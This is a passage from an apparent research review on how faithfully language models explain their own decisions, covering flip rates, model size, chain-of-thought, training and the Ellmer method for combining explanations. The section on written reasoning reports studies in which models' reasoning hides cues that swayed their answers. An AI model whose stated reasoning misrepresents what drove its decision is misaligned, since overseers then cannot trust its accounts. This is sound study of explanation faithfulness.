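Keeping the conversation gave the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 settings. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that having the original prediction in the context helps. This is another reason to ask for the answer in one message and the explanation in the next. But the average gain is under four points and varies widely. On film reviews, Llama 8B gained 17 points, while Qwen 72B lost nine.

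Asking for reasons first produced the closest edits in 15 settings and the best match with human evidence in 15. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also lowers faithfulness. Faithfulness is lower than when the conversation is kept, but that comparison changes two things at once, because the published reasons-first prompts also start a new conversation. Compared with the plain request in a new conversation, asking for reasons first gave a higher flip rate in 11 of the 20 settings. The clearest harm was to the three largest Qwen models, whose flip rates fell on both tasks, by seven to eleven points on film reviews.

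Restricting the edits to listed words may explain much of this. It makes the edits smaller, and the model can't change an important word that the list leaves out. The edits then look more like what a person would point to, so they are more plausible, but they don't reverse the answer more reliably than edits from the same conversation.

### Model size

The choice of model had a much larger effect than the choice of prompt. Here are the flip rates of the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over the three prompts. B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

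| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3, 1B and 70B | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B and 72B | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Statements | Llama 3, 1B and 70B | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Statements | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B and 72B | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Across all settings, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. Each doubling in size went with a rise in flip rate of about 12 percentage points, roughly three times the average gain from keeping the conversation. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits within human-marked evidence (rank correlation 0.78). Size was only weakly related to how close the edited text stayed to the original, so the larger models did not get more flips simply by rewriting more.

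The gain from larger models averaged 12 points, but it varied by task. On film reviews, Llama's flip rate levelled off at 0.90 with the 8B model, and the 70B model did no better. On the statement task, the rate rose from 0.63 at 8B to 0.89 at 70B.

Kalyvas and colleagues take the trend as evidence that larger models are better at identifying what their own decisions depend on. A simpler possibility is that small models are just poor editors, since any capable writer can turn a negative film review into a positive one without knowing how a particular classifier works. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could have each model classify edits that another model wrote. If those edits flipped the answer just as often, the flip rate would measure writing skill more than self-knowledge.

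Mayne and colleagues found a similar flattening when they tested whether explanations help other models predict the next answer. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with every step in size, from 11% at 0.6B to 36% at 32B. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it jumped from 18% at 1B to 37% at 4B and then levelled off. Among commercial models, whose sizes are undisclosed, the most capable version did not always have the highest gain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28%, compared with 34% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayne and colleagues conclude that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops helping beyond a modest level. They also note that earlier studies found positive, mixed and negative trends with size.

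Even among one developer's models, the ranking depends on the test. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 ordered its cited features better than Claude Opus 4.6 when recommending financial advisors. The correlation between the stated order and the combined necessity and sufficiency scores was 0.445 for Sonnet and 0.178 for Opus. But Opus was better at choosing which features to cite. In 51% of its responses, it left out a feature with a higher necessity score than one it cited, compared with 64% for Sonnet.

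### How much explanations help, and whether wording matters

Mayne and colleagues report the results most favourable to self-explanations, with a positive average gain for every model. For GPT-5.2, for example, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.1% with them. They randomly varied whether the model answered or explained first, so the result does not depend on one order.

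The gain depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, it was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30%, which means its explanations made the predictions worse.

Part of the benefit came from reducing one type of predictor error. Without an explanation, the predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With an explanation, this fell to 12 to 20%. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the explanations correcting predictor errors. However, a confident argument for the first answer might have the same effect even if it gave the wrong reasons, by making the predictor more likely to predict that the answer would stay the same. The stronger predictors made this error less often, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about five percentage points, compared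 with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording mattered by giving Qwen3-32B three different roles on the heart disease, income and breast cancer datasets. For heart disease, the roles were a diagnosis assistant, a physician and a cardiologist.

| Role in the prompt | Normalised gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General | 27.4% | 23.7 to 30.8% |
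| Professional | 29.9% | 26.4 to 33.4% |
| Specialist | 26.3% | 22.8 to 29.7% |

The intervals overlap heavily, so the role made no clear difference. This suggests that small changes in wording may matter little, but the experiment covers only one model and three versions of the same kind of prompt. It doesn't compare zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether an automatic search could find prompts that produce more faithful explanations.

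### More reasoning and self-checking

Pawar and colleagues tested whether more chain of thought improves explanations by comparing GPT-5.4's four reasoning settings. The first two rows of the table show how often a feature the model did not cite had a higher sufficiency score than one it cited. The other rows show the correlation between the stated order of the three cited features and their measured scores.

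| Measure | Off | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature left out, advisor task | 76% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Stronger feature left out, risk task | 25% | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| Order against necessity, advisor task | 0.194 | 0.428 | 0.452 | 0.353 |
| Order against sufficiency, advisor task | 0.288 | 0.515 | 0.450 | 0.498 |
| Order against necessity, risk task | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.475 | 0.356 |
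| Order against sufficiency, risk task | 0.524 | 0.589 | 0.637 | 0.480 |

Explanations had fewer omissions at each higher level of reasoning effort, but the order of the cited features did not improve in the same way. The correlation peaked at low or medium effort in the advisor task and at medium effort in the risk task, then fell in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, sufficiency in the advisor task, it peaked at low effort, fell at medium and partly recovered at high. Developers may therefore gain from high effort if they need the right features on the list, but they have little reason to go beyond medium if they rely on the order.

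Tied scores may also have contributed to the drop in omissions, because an omission counts only if the uncited feature scores strictly higher. When the researchers keep one client field and mark the other 17 as unknown, a model that reasons longer might default to a different advisor whichever field they keep. All the sufficiency scores for that client would then be zero, and the test would find no omission, however poor the list of cited features was. Pawar and colleagues do not report how often this happened at each level of effort.

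Mayne and colleagues found that extra reasoning did little to improve scores on their own measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better at its highest setting than with reasoning off, while any trend for GPT-5.2 was within the margin of error. Across eight commercial models, the correlations between reasoning length and the helpfulness of explanations were all slightly negative, between −0.02 and −0.06. Hard questions might lead to both longer reasoning and less predictable answers, so these correlations don't show that reasoning does harm.

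Pawar and colleagues tested four procedures for getting a model to check its explanation, such as imagining changed inputs or revising a draft. None consistently improved the agreement between the stated order and the necessity scores.

These instructions may have had little chance to help. The study's main prompt already told the model to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether that feature alone would determine it. But considering a changed input within one reply doesn't test how the model would actually answer it. For the invented cameras, the model could wrongly write that changing the brand would turn the "no" into a "yes", and a researcher would have to run the edited listings to find the error.

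### When the written reasoning is the explanation

In this research, "chain-of-thought" can mean reasoning that the model writes before giving an explanation, or the explanation itself. In all the results so far, it has the first meaning. The model writes its steps and then gives a ranking or an edit, which the researchers test. But people often read the steps as the explanation, and the steps can be more or less faithful than the ranking that follows them.

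In the invented camera example, the written steps mentioned only the model names and sensor widths. The ranking that followed also included resolution, an important field that had the second-highest necessity score.

Two studies from 2023 shaped the research on written reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals a hidden bias. In this kind of test, researchers add a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards one answer, then check whether the written steps mention the cue. For the cameras, the cue could be a set of worked examples that all have the answer "no". In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues studied whether the answer depends on the written steps. Pawar and colleagues summarise this work as showing that plausible reasoning may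 not reflect what influenced an answer, and that faithfulness varies across models and settings.

Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a hidden-cue test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and the reasoning again often failed to reflect what had swayed the answer. But Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests are losing their value because better models follow the cues less often, and if a cue doesn't change the answer, there is nothing for the reasoning to reveal. They cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document on the model's testing, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests for the faithfulness of reasoning.

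Mayne and colleagues used their prediction test to compare the two kinds of explanation in the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning is visible. They gave the predictors either the model's reasoning or the explanation it wrote for the user. Both helped the predictors, but the explanation for the user helped more for every model in the family.

This suggests that a user who has both should probably start with the final explanation, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning is less faithful. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant part of the reasoning. The prompt also told the model to explain its answer in the final text, but nothing required the reasoning to state which features mattered. A fairer comparison would have another model condense the reasoning to the length of the explanation before the predictors read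 it.

### Training models to explain themselves

Prompts can only draw on what a model is already able to do. Training can change that, but it needs examples of faithful explanations, and nobody has a supply of explanations that are known to be faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* gets around this by building the examples from the model's own behaviour:

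1. Let the model classify a text.
2. Replace each word in turn with a redaction marker and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.
3. Take the word with the largest fall as the explanation.
4. Write it in one of three styles: naming the word, redacting it, or replacing it with a word that should reverse the answer.

The researchers tested the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu 2, a family of chat models built on Llama 2, on identifying the sentiment of short messages, the logical relation between sentences, and the topics of news stories. They trained each model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 of its original training examples to preserve its other skills. Then they asked for explanations of new texts and counted how often making the model's edit, or removing the word it named, changed its answer.

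The share of faithful explanations rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. These are the results for sentiment:

| Style | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Redacting the word | 0.102 | 0.271 | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Replacing the word | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.303 | 0.595 |

Training on the correct labels alone brought little or no improvement in most cases, so the gain came from the explanations and not just from more training on the task.

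The test is hard, which helps explain why the scores still look low after training. Even the constructed explanations, which name the single most influential word, changed the 7B model's answer only 34% of the time, so a score of 0.300 for naming the word is close to the best this method could be expected to produce.

Training on one style also improved the others. A model that had learned only to name the most important word became better at deleting or replacing words to reverse its own answer. The researchers suggest that training may improve a model's broader ability to explain, not just the format it practised. This is encouraging, but all three styles depend on finding the same word in the training data, so a model that learns to find it has learned most of what each style requires. The evidence would be much stronger if the improvement carried over from single words to free-text reasons,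 or to a record with many fields.

Mayne and colleagues also examined versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved at different points in its ordinary training. Their results suggest explanations may become more faithful during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, even though this training didn't target faithfulness.

A few-shot prompt could use measured explanations without any training. For the shop's camera listings, a developer would run a necessity test on ten pairs and put the measured rankings into the prompt as worked examples. If the model then gave more faithful rankings on new listings than it did when the rankings in the examples were shuffled, it would have learned something about its own decisions from the measured rankings.

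## Combining explanations from several prompts

An obvious remedy for an odd ranking from one prompt is to use several prompts and keep the features that recur. Teofili and colleagues do this in Ellmer, which combines self-explanation with post-hoc explanation. Ellmer uses the self-explanations from the three prompt types to select a few features, then applies a post-hoc method that tests only those features by changing the input.

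### How Ellmer selects features

1. Get an attribution from the model under each of the three prompts.
2. Take the k highest-scoring features from each attribution. At first, k is half the number of fields, or five if the features are single words.
3. Count how many of the three lists contain each feature.
4. Keep the k features with the highest counts. These are the consensus set.
5. Add up the attribution scores of the features in the set. If the sum does not exceed 0.5, increase k and go back to step 2, until the sum is high enough or the set contains every feature.
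6. Run a post-hoc method that may change only the features in the consensus set.

Step 5 prevents the search from being limited to features that the model scores as unimportant. But it relies on those scores, so it can't detect an influential feature that the model scores too low. Teofili and colleagues also don't say which prompt's scores they add up, or whether they rescale them first. In the invented zero-shot scores for the cameras, the model name scores 0.9 and passes the threshold on its own. If the five scores are rescaled to add up to 1, its score falls to 0.38, and the set needs at least one more field to pass.

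For step 6, the study uses three post-hoc methods:

- **Lemon** adapts LIME to the matching of records and produces attribution scores.
- **Minun** produces counterfactuals. It looks for the shortest series of word insertions, deletions and replacements, on the way from one record to the other, that flips the answer.
- **Certa** produces both scores and counterfactuals by copying values from other records.

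*CERTEM* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated Certa on earlier deep-learning systems for matching records, before it was used on language models. For the invented cameras, Certa would look for a third listing that the language model does match with listing B, perhaps another shop's entry for the Solva 70. It would then copy values from that listing into listing A, a few fields at a time, until the "no" became a "yes", and repeat this with other listings. A field's score is the share of flips in which it was among the changed fields. This differs from the necessity score used so far, which is based on changing one field on its own. For the counterfactual, Certa picks the set of fields whose changes flip the answer most reliably.

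### The consensus set for the two cameras

Half of the five camera fields is 2.5, which rounds up to k = 3. The three rankings give these counts:

| Field | Zero-shot top three | Few-shot top three | Chain-of-thought top three | Count | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0.9 |
| Sensor | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0.2 |
| Price | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 0.1 |
| Brand | Yes | No | No | 1 | 0.0 |
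| Resolution | No | No | Yes | 1 | 0.6 |

The consensus set is model name, sensor and price, the same as the few-shot top three. It leaves out brand, which has no measured influence, but it also leaves out resolution, the second most influential field. Its mean necessity is 0.40, compared with an average of 0.43 across the three single-prompt lists and 0.57 for the chain-of-thought list. Picking one of the three prompts at random would therefore have been better on average than combining them in this case.

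The post-hoc step can correct these errors only when a field was wrongly included, not when one was wrongly excluded. Changing price and sensor and recording the answers would take a few extra queries and show that both matter little. The step would never change resolution, so the final explanation couldn't include it.

How often this happens depends on how good the short lists are. In the advisor task of Pawar and colleagues, the strongest feature a model did not cite had a mean necessity of 0.698, close to the 0.731 of the feature it cited first. Noise inflates the 0.698 somewhat, but a search limited to the three cited features could still miss a lot.

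A larger k would help but require more queries. Pawar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, rank every available feature for 40 inputs in each task. In the advisor task, mean necessity fell from 0.359 at rank three to 0.208 at rank four, which seems to support stopping at three. But in 55% of the responses, at least one feature ranked below third scored higher than the weakest of the top three.

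The consensus set can also change abruptly. If a second few-shot run swapped price and resolution, which are next to each other in its ranking, resolution would have a count of two and price a count of one. Resolution would then replace price in the set, raising mean necessity from 0.40 to 0.57.

### Other ways to combine the rankings

Counting appearances in the top k ignores everything else in the rankings. A feature that just misses every list gets the same count as one that comes last every time. With three prompts, a count can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so ties are common. If k were 4 for the cameras, model name and sensor would have three votes each, and the other three fields would tie for the last two places with two votes each. Teofili and colleagues don't say how Ellmer breaks such ties.

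Averaging the ranks uses each prompt's full ranking. The model name averages 1 and sensor 2.67. Brand and price now tie for third at 3.67, and resolution comes last at 4 because the zero-shot and few-shot prompts ranked it fifth and fourth, respectively. Averaging needs complete rankings, so if the prompts ask for only three features, someone has to decide what rank an unlisted feature gets.

Averaging the scores takes into account how much weight a feature gets under each prompt. The table below uses the zero-shot scores from the original example and invented scores that fit the other two rankings. The last column divides each feature's average by the standard deviation of its scores across the explanations, so that features with less consistent scores count for less. Rieger and Hansen proposed this method in 2019, and *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*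 (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) describes it.

| Field | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Average | Standard deviation | Average / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | Undefined |
| Sensor | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 2.8 |
| Resolution | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Price | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
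| Brand | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.4 |

The plain average ranks the three most influential fields highest because resolution scored high under the chain-of-thought prompt. This result depends on the invented numbers: if brand had scored 0.85 instead of 0.6 under the zero-shot prompt, it would average 0.38 and replace resolution in third place. Averaging can preserve a feature that scores high under only one prompt, whether or not that score is accurate. It also requires a common scale, since scores from 0 to 10 under one prompt would dominate the average.

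Dividing by the standard deviation moves resolution back below price, but it can inflate the result for a field that every prompt scored the same. The standard deviation is then zero, so the formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.01, a field that every prompt scored 0.1 would get 0.1/0.01 = 10, well ahead of the sensor. Self-explanations use few distinct scores, so prompts could often agree by accident.

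Here are the fields that each rule would keep:

| Rule | Fields kept | Mean necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Most appearances in the top three | Model name, sensor, price | 0.40 |
| Best average rank | Model name, sensor, and brand or price | 0.37 or 0.40 |
| Highest average score | Model name, sensor, resolution | 0.57 |
| Average score / standard deviation | Model name, sensor, price | 0.40 |
| In every top three | Model name | 0.90 |

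Requiring unanimity avoids ties and keeps out most stray features, but the result can be very short or empty. It also excludes correct features that appear on only a few lists. Keeping every feature that appears on at least one list would instead retain all five camera fields and save no queries.

Voting makes common features more common and rare ones rarer. If each prompt independently lists a feature with probability p, the probability that at least two of three prompts list it is 3p² − 2p³. This is 74% when p is 2/3 but only 26% when p is 1/3. Voting therefore helps with features that most prompts identify correctly and hurts with features that only a minority find, such as resolution here.

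Another option is to have the model merge its own answers. Pawar and colleagues tried a prompt of this kind and found no consistent gains. This is the closest there is to a direct test of combined self-explanations, but the experiment was exploratory and did not combine separate explanations from different prompt types. Merging this way also leaves the handling of ties and rare features to the model, and nobody can check which rule it applied.

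### What an average guarantees

Averaging has one mathematical advantage over voting. Decker and colleagues prove a result for explanations of the same answer and for quality measures based on squared error:

error of the average = average error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between each explanation and the mean explanation. It can't be negative, so the averaged explanation is never worse than the individual ones are on average.

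The camera scores illustrate this when the necessity scores serve as the standard. The squared errors add up to 0.78 for the zero-shot scores, 0.35 for few-shot and 0.41 for chain-of-thought, an average of 0.51. The diversity is 0.18, so the averaged scores have an error of 0.51 − 0.18 = 0.33. That is slightly better than the best single prompt, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The theorem also doesn't apply to the consensus set, which comes from counting top-k appearances rather than averaging scores. That is why the consensus set could have a lower mean necessity than the single lists do on average.

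In the experiments of Decker and colleagues, plain averaging often lost to the best individual method. They combined several post-hoc methods for image classifiers and measured how much the explanation moved when the image changed slightly. Lower is better:

| Image classifier | Best single method | Plain average | Weighted by disagreement | Weights optimised for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
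| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.582 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.476 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.518 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.568 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.631 | 0.473 |

The plain average beat the best single method on only one of the five classifiers. The optimised weights, which Decker and colleagues compute separately for each prediction, beat the best single method on all five. When they optimised the weights for faithfulness instead, the explanations were less robust than the plain average on four classifiers. Robustness and faithfulness are different goals, and the best weights for one can be poor for the other.

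For the cameras, weights of about 8% for zero-shot, 49% for few-shot and 43% for chain-of-thought minimise the error, lowering it from 0.33 to 0.30. But finding these weights requires the necessity scores, and anyone who has those no longer needs the self-explanations. A developer could perhaps learn one set of weights from a few dozen tested listings and reuse it on the rest of the catalogue.

Other work on combining post-hoc explanations had somewhat different aims. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) used aggregation to concentrate the scores on fewer features, and slightly reduced complexity. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) found that combined explanations were more robust than those from single methods. It describes the combination as conservative because it accounts for how much the methods agree on each feature. Both papers combined explanations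 from procedures that examined the model from outside. Three self-explanations all come from the same language model, so they may share more errors.

### How much stability more prompts can add

Errors that the prompts share limit what averaging can achieve. Take the error in one feature's score, and suppose that across many inputs it has variance σ² under each prompt and correlation ρ between any two prompts. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. With n prompts, there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum of the errors by n divides its variance by n²:

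variance of the mean = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If the errors were independent (ρ = 0), three prompts would cut the variance to a third. If they were identical (ρ = 1), adding prompts would not reduce it.

Stability can improve faster than accuracy. Suppose the correlation comes from an error that all prompts share on a given input. If two researchers each average n different prompts, this shared error is in both averages and cancels when they compare results. The difference between their averages has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.4 as an arbitrary example, and variances as multiples of σ², this gives:

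| Prompts averaged | Variance of the error | Variance of the difference between two such averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 0 |

With enough prompts, the researchers would agree perfectly, but 40% of the original error variance would remain. Averaging also doesn't remove a constant bias, such as overrating the brand in every camera pair, because a constant bias isn't part of the variance.

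We can't infer ρ from the tau values that Teofili and colleagues measured between prompts. Tau also reflects agreement on features that both rankings place correctly, whereas ρ concerns only their errors.

The formula may explain why Teofili and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added other prompts to the three, such as different forms of chain-of-thought and zero-shot prompts with examples. If ρ is 0.4, a fourth prompt lowers the error variance by only another 0.05σ². The added prompts were also variants of existing ones, so their errors were probably more correlated than that. Alternatively, the post-hoc step could have hidden an improvement, since it measures the selected features again. The paper gives no figures for these trials, so it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right.

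### Ellmer's results

Ellmer's explanations are much more faithful than self-explanations and nearly as faithful as those from full post-hoc methods. The table shows the average area under the F1 curve for whole fields, where lower is better. Few-shot prompts produced the best self-explanations on this measure.

| Model | Few-shot self-explanation | Ellmer with Lemon | Lemon alone | Ellmer with Certa | Certa alone |
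|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

On the real camera listings, Llama's area falls from 0.43 with a few-shot self-explanation to 0.08 with Ellmer and Certa. On FakER, the stress test with 105 fields per record, ChatGPT-5's area falls from 0.66 to 0.17, compared with 0.14 for Certa alone.

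The published figures appear to contain copying errors. All 40 of Llama's values for whole fields are identical to its values for single words, and all 40 of Claude's values for whole fields are identical to ChatGPT-5's values for single words. At most four of the six sets of results are therefore independent. The remaining sets show the same pattern, so the overall finding probably holds, but the exact figures for Llama and for Claude's whole fields are uncertain.

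For counterfactuals, the results for single words are the safer comparison, because some of the flip rates for whole-field self-explanations are doubtful. These are the average flip rates:

| Model | Few-shot self-explanation | Ellmer with Minun | Minun alone | Ellmer with Certa | Certa alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
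| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Certa's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Certa starts from a record known to get the opposite answer, so copying every value from that record must flip the answer. Ellmer has no such guarantee, since it can copy only the features in the consensus set. Its score of 1.00 suggests that these features were enough, but Teofili and colleagues don't report how often the restricted search found no working edit, or how large the edits were.

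Ellmer's attributions also match its counterfactuals better than Certa's do on one measure. For whole fields, the share of the attribution score that falls on the edited features is 0.45–0.50 with Certa and 0.65–0.85 with Ellmer. Much of this increase may come simply from limiting which fields the explanations can use. If the attribution and the counterfactual can use only the same three of five fields, an edit to one of them covers a third of the score on average, compared with a fifth when all five are available. The top-k overlap, which doesn't add up scores, falls for ChatGPT-5 and Llama and barely changes for Claude.

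Field and word rankings still disagree after the post-hoc step. In the preprint, Teofili and colleagues report an average tau between the two rankings of 0.14 for ChatGPT-5, 0.17 for Llama and 0.39 for Claude when Ellmer uses Certa. These values are higher than the near-zero values for self-explanations but still low for two descriptions of the same decision.

### What Ellmer saves

Teofili and colleagues measure compute by the number of tokens the language model processes. The abstract of their paper reports a reduction in tokens of up to an order of magnitude compared with full post-hoc methods, while the results section reports one to two orders of magnitude. Across 60 experimental conditions, self-explanations used the fewest tokens, followed by Ellmer and then full post-hoc methods, which were slightly but significantly better in quality than Ellmer. The p-values are very small (below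 10⁻²⁰ for the quality gap between self-explanations and the other two), but the conditions reuse the same ten datasets and three models, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence.

The saving depends mostly on the initial number of features. When the features are whole fields, k starts at half the number of fields, so a method that tests each field separately can save at most half of its queries. Methods that test combinations can save more, because going from eight fields to four reduces the number of possible combinations from 255 to 15, although Certa and Lemon don't necessarily try them all.

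The reduction in queries is much larger for single words. Camera records in the study average 229 words, so changing each word in a pair once would take about 458 queries. Changing only the five words in a consensus set would take five.

Against this, Ellmer has to pay for three self-explanations, and the few-shot one isn't cheap. Its prompt includes ten worked pairs as well as the pair to be explained, so the model reads about 11 pairs where a plain query has one. The three prompts together come to about 13 pairs of listings. Counting only the text of the listings, a rough estimate for the cameras looks like this:

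| Test | All features | Consensus set, including the three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Five fields, ten runs each | 50 pairs read | 43 pairs read |
| 458 words, one run each | 458 pairs read | 18 pairs read |

The consensus set requires 14% fewer pairs in the first case and 96% fewer in the second. For the shop's five-field listings, the reduction would hardly be worth the risk of losing resolution. With only three runs per field, the consensus set would require 22 pairs, compared with 15 for testing everything.

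### Recurrence or new queries

Unlike a self-explanation, Ellmer selects features that recur across prompts and measures their influence with new queries to the model. The published comparisons show that the whole procedure beats self-explanations, but not how much each step contributes.

The quality of Ellmer's explanations probably comes mostly from the new queries, since Ellmer scores about as well as the post-hoc method it uses, whether that is Lemon or Certa. For whole fields, Ellmer with Certa beats the unrestricted version of Lemon with all three models, so the choice of post-hoc method matters more than whether a consensus set restricts it. The recurrence step can't measure influence, because it only rearranges what the model has already written.

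The selection must include the decisive features, but this may be easy. If removing one field is enough to ruin the model's matching, any set that contains that field will do well in the faithfulness test. For the invented cameras, all three single prompts list the model name, and a random set of three fields would include it 60% of the time. Results that barely differ from those of the full method therefore don't show that three prompts are better than one.

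The sensitivity analysis fits this reading. When Teofili and colleagues varied the threshold of 0.5, which controls the size of the set, the results with Certa hardly changed. With Lemon and Minun, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 improved the explanations, but higher values improved them little further. They did not vary how Ellmer selects its features.

The missing control is a run in which the same post-hoc method gets the same number of features from a single prompt, or at random. Neither the paper nor the preprint includes one, and the instructions that Teofili and colleagues publish with their code don't mention one either. The gain from recurrence is therefore untested. An experiment could measure it by giving Certa sets of equal size from different sources:

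| Source of the features | What comparing it with the consensus set would show |
|---|---|
| Random choice | Whether the self-explanations help at all |
| One few-shot prompt | Whether combining several explanations helps |
| Three runs of the few-shot prompt | Whether different prompts help more than repeated runs |
| Necessity scores for every feature | How often the consensus set loses an influential feature |

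The experiment would also need to specify the prompt for the post-hoc queries, which Teofili and colleagues don't do. With a zero-shot prompt, the final explanation would describe only the zero-shot decision, even though two of the three lists used to produce it came from other prompts.

A small change to Ellmer could reduce the risk of omissions without waiting for these results. The post-hoc method could test one or two random features outside the consensus set each time, and enlarge the set if changing them flips the answer. For the cameras, only brand and resolution are outside the set, so one extra test would have an even chance of picking resolution.

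## Does agreement show that explanations are accurate?

When several prompts lead a model to cite the same features, the explanations are somewhat more likely to be faithful. How much more likely depends on how often the prompts would produce the same mistake, and few studies have measured that.

### The case for trusting agreement

If two people who have never spoken to each other report the same thing, it is probably true, because two independent mistakes would rarely coincide. The same reasoning can apply to explanations. Suppose an explanation cites an influential feature with probability 0.7 and a feature without influence with probability 0.3. These are invented numbers. One citation then favours influence by

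0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 to 1

Two independent citations favour it by (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.3), or 5.4 to 1, and three by 12.7 to 1.

Independence has a strict meaning here. For a feature whose influence we already know, learning that one explanation cites it must not change the probability that the other does. Suppose instead that the second explanation repeats the first 80% of the time and is independent the rest of the time:

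both cite an influential feature: 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.658

both cite a feature without influence: 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.258

The ratio is now 2.6 to 1, so the second citation adds little to the 2.3 to 1 from the first. The table converts these ratios into the probability that a cited feature is influential, for inputs with few features and inputs with many. In the last row, the second and third explanations each repeat the first explanation 80% of the time.

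| Citations of one feature | Ratio | If 2 of 5 features are influential | If 3 of 18 are influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known yet | 1 | 40% | 17% |
| One | 2.3 | 61% | 32% |
| Two, independent | 5.4 | 78% | 52% |
| Two, with repetition | 2.6 | 63% | 34% |
| Three, independent | 12.7 | 89% | 72% |
| Three, with repetition | 2.8 | 65% | 36% |

With 18 features, even when two explanations independently cite the same feature, the chance that it had any influence is close to even, because most features have no influence and some of those get cited anyway.

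### Why prompts to one model are not independent

The same model weights produce the explanations under zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, so every explanation reflects the same learned standard for a good reason and the same prominent features of the input. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other model families were about 90% as useful as a model's own explanations for predicting its answers. Much of a model's explanation may therefore be what any capable model would write about that input, regardless of what caused the decision being explained.

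Parcalabescu and Frank raise the possibility that a model uses separate mechanisms to answer and to explain. If it does, three matching explanations could accurately show how the model explains its answers and still be wrong about how it reaches them.

A small model of this problem gives a limit on what agreement can add. Suppose that explanations cite obvious features with probability 0.9 and other features with probability 0.1, whether or not they have any influence. Suppose too that 75% of influential features are obvious, compared with 25% of the rest. The chance of a citation is the same as before:

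influential: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

without influence: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

One citation again favours influence by 2.3 to 1. Two citations give 0.61/0.21, or 2.9 to 1, and three give 3.0 to 1. More prompts could not raise the ratio above 3, because agreement only confirms that the feature is obvious, and obvious features are three times as common among influential features as among the others. If they were equally common in both groups, even perfect agreement would not be evidence of influence.

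Once researchers have tested which features influence the model's answer, they can check for this kind of dependence by counting how often the explanations from two prompts both cite a feature that has no influence. In this example, both explanations would cite 9% of such features if they were independent, 21% if obviousness drove the citations, and 26% if one explanation repeated the other 80% of the time.

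### A unanimous error

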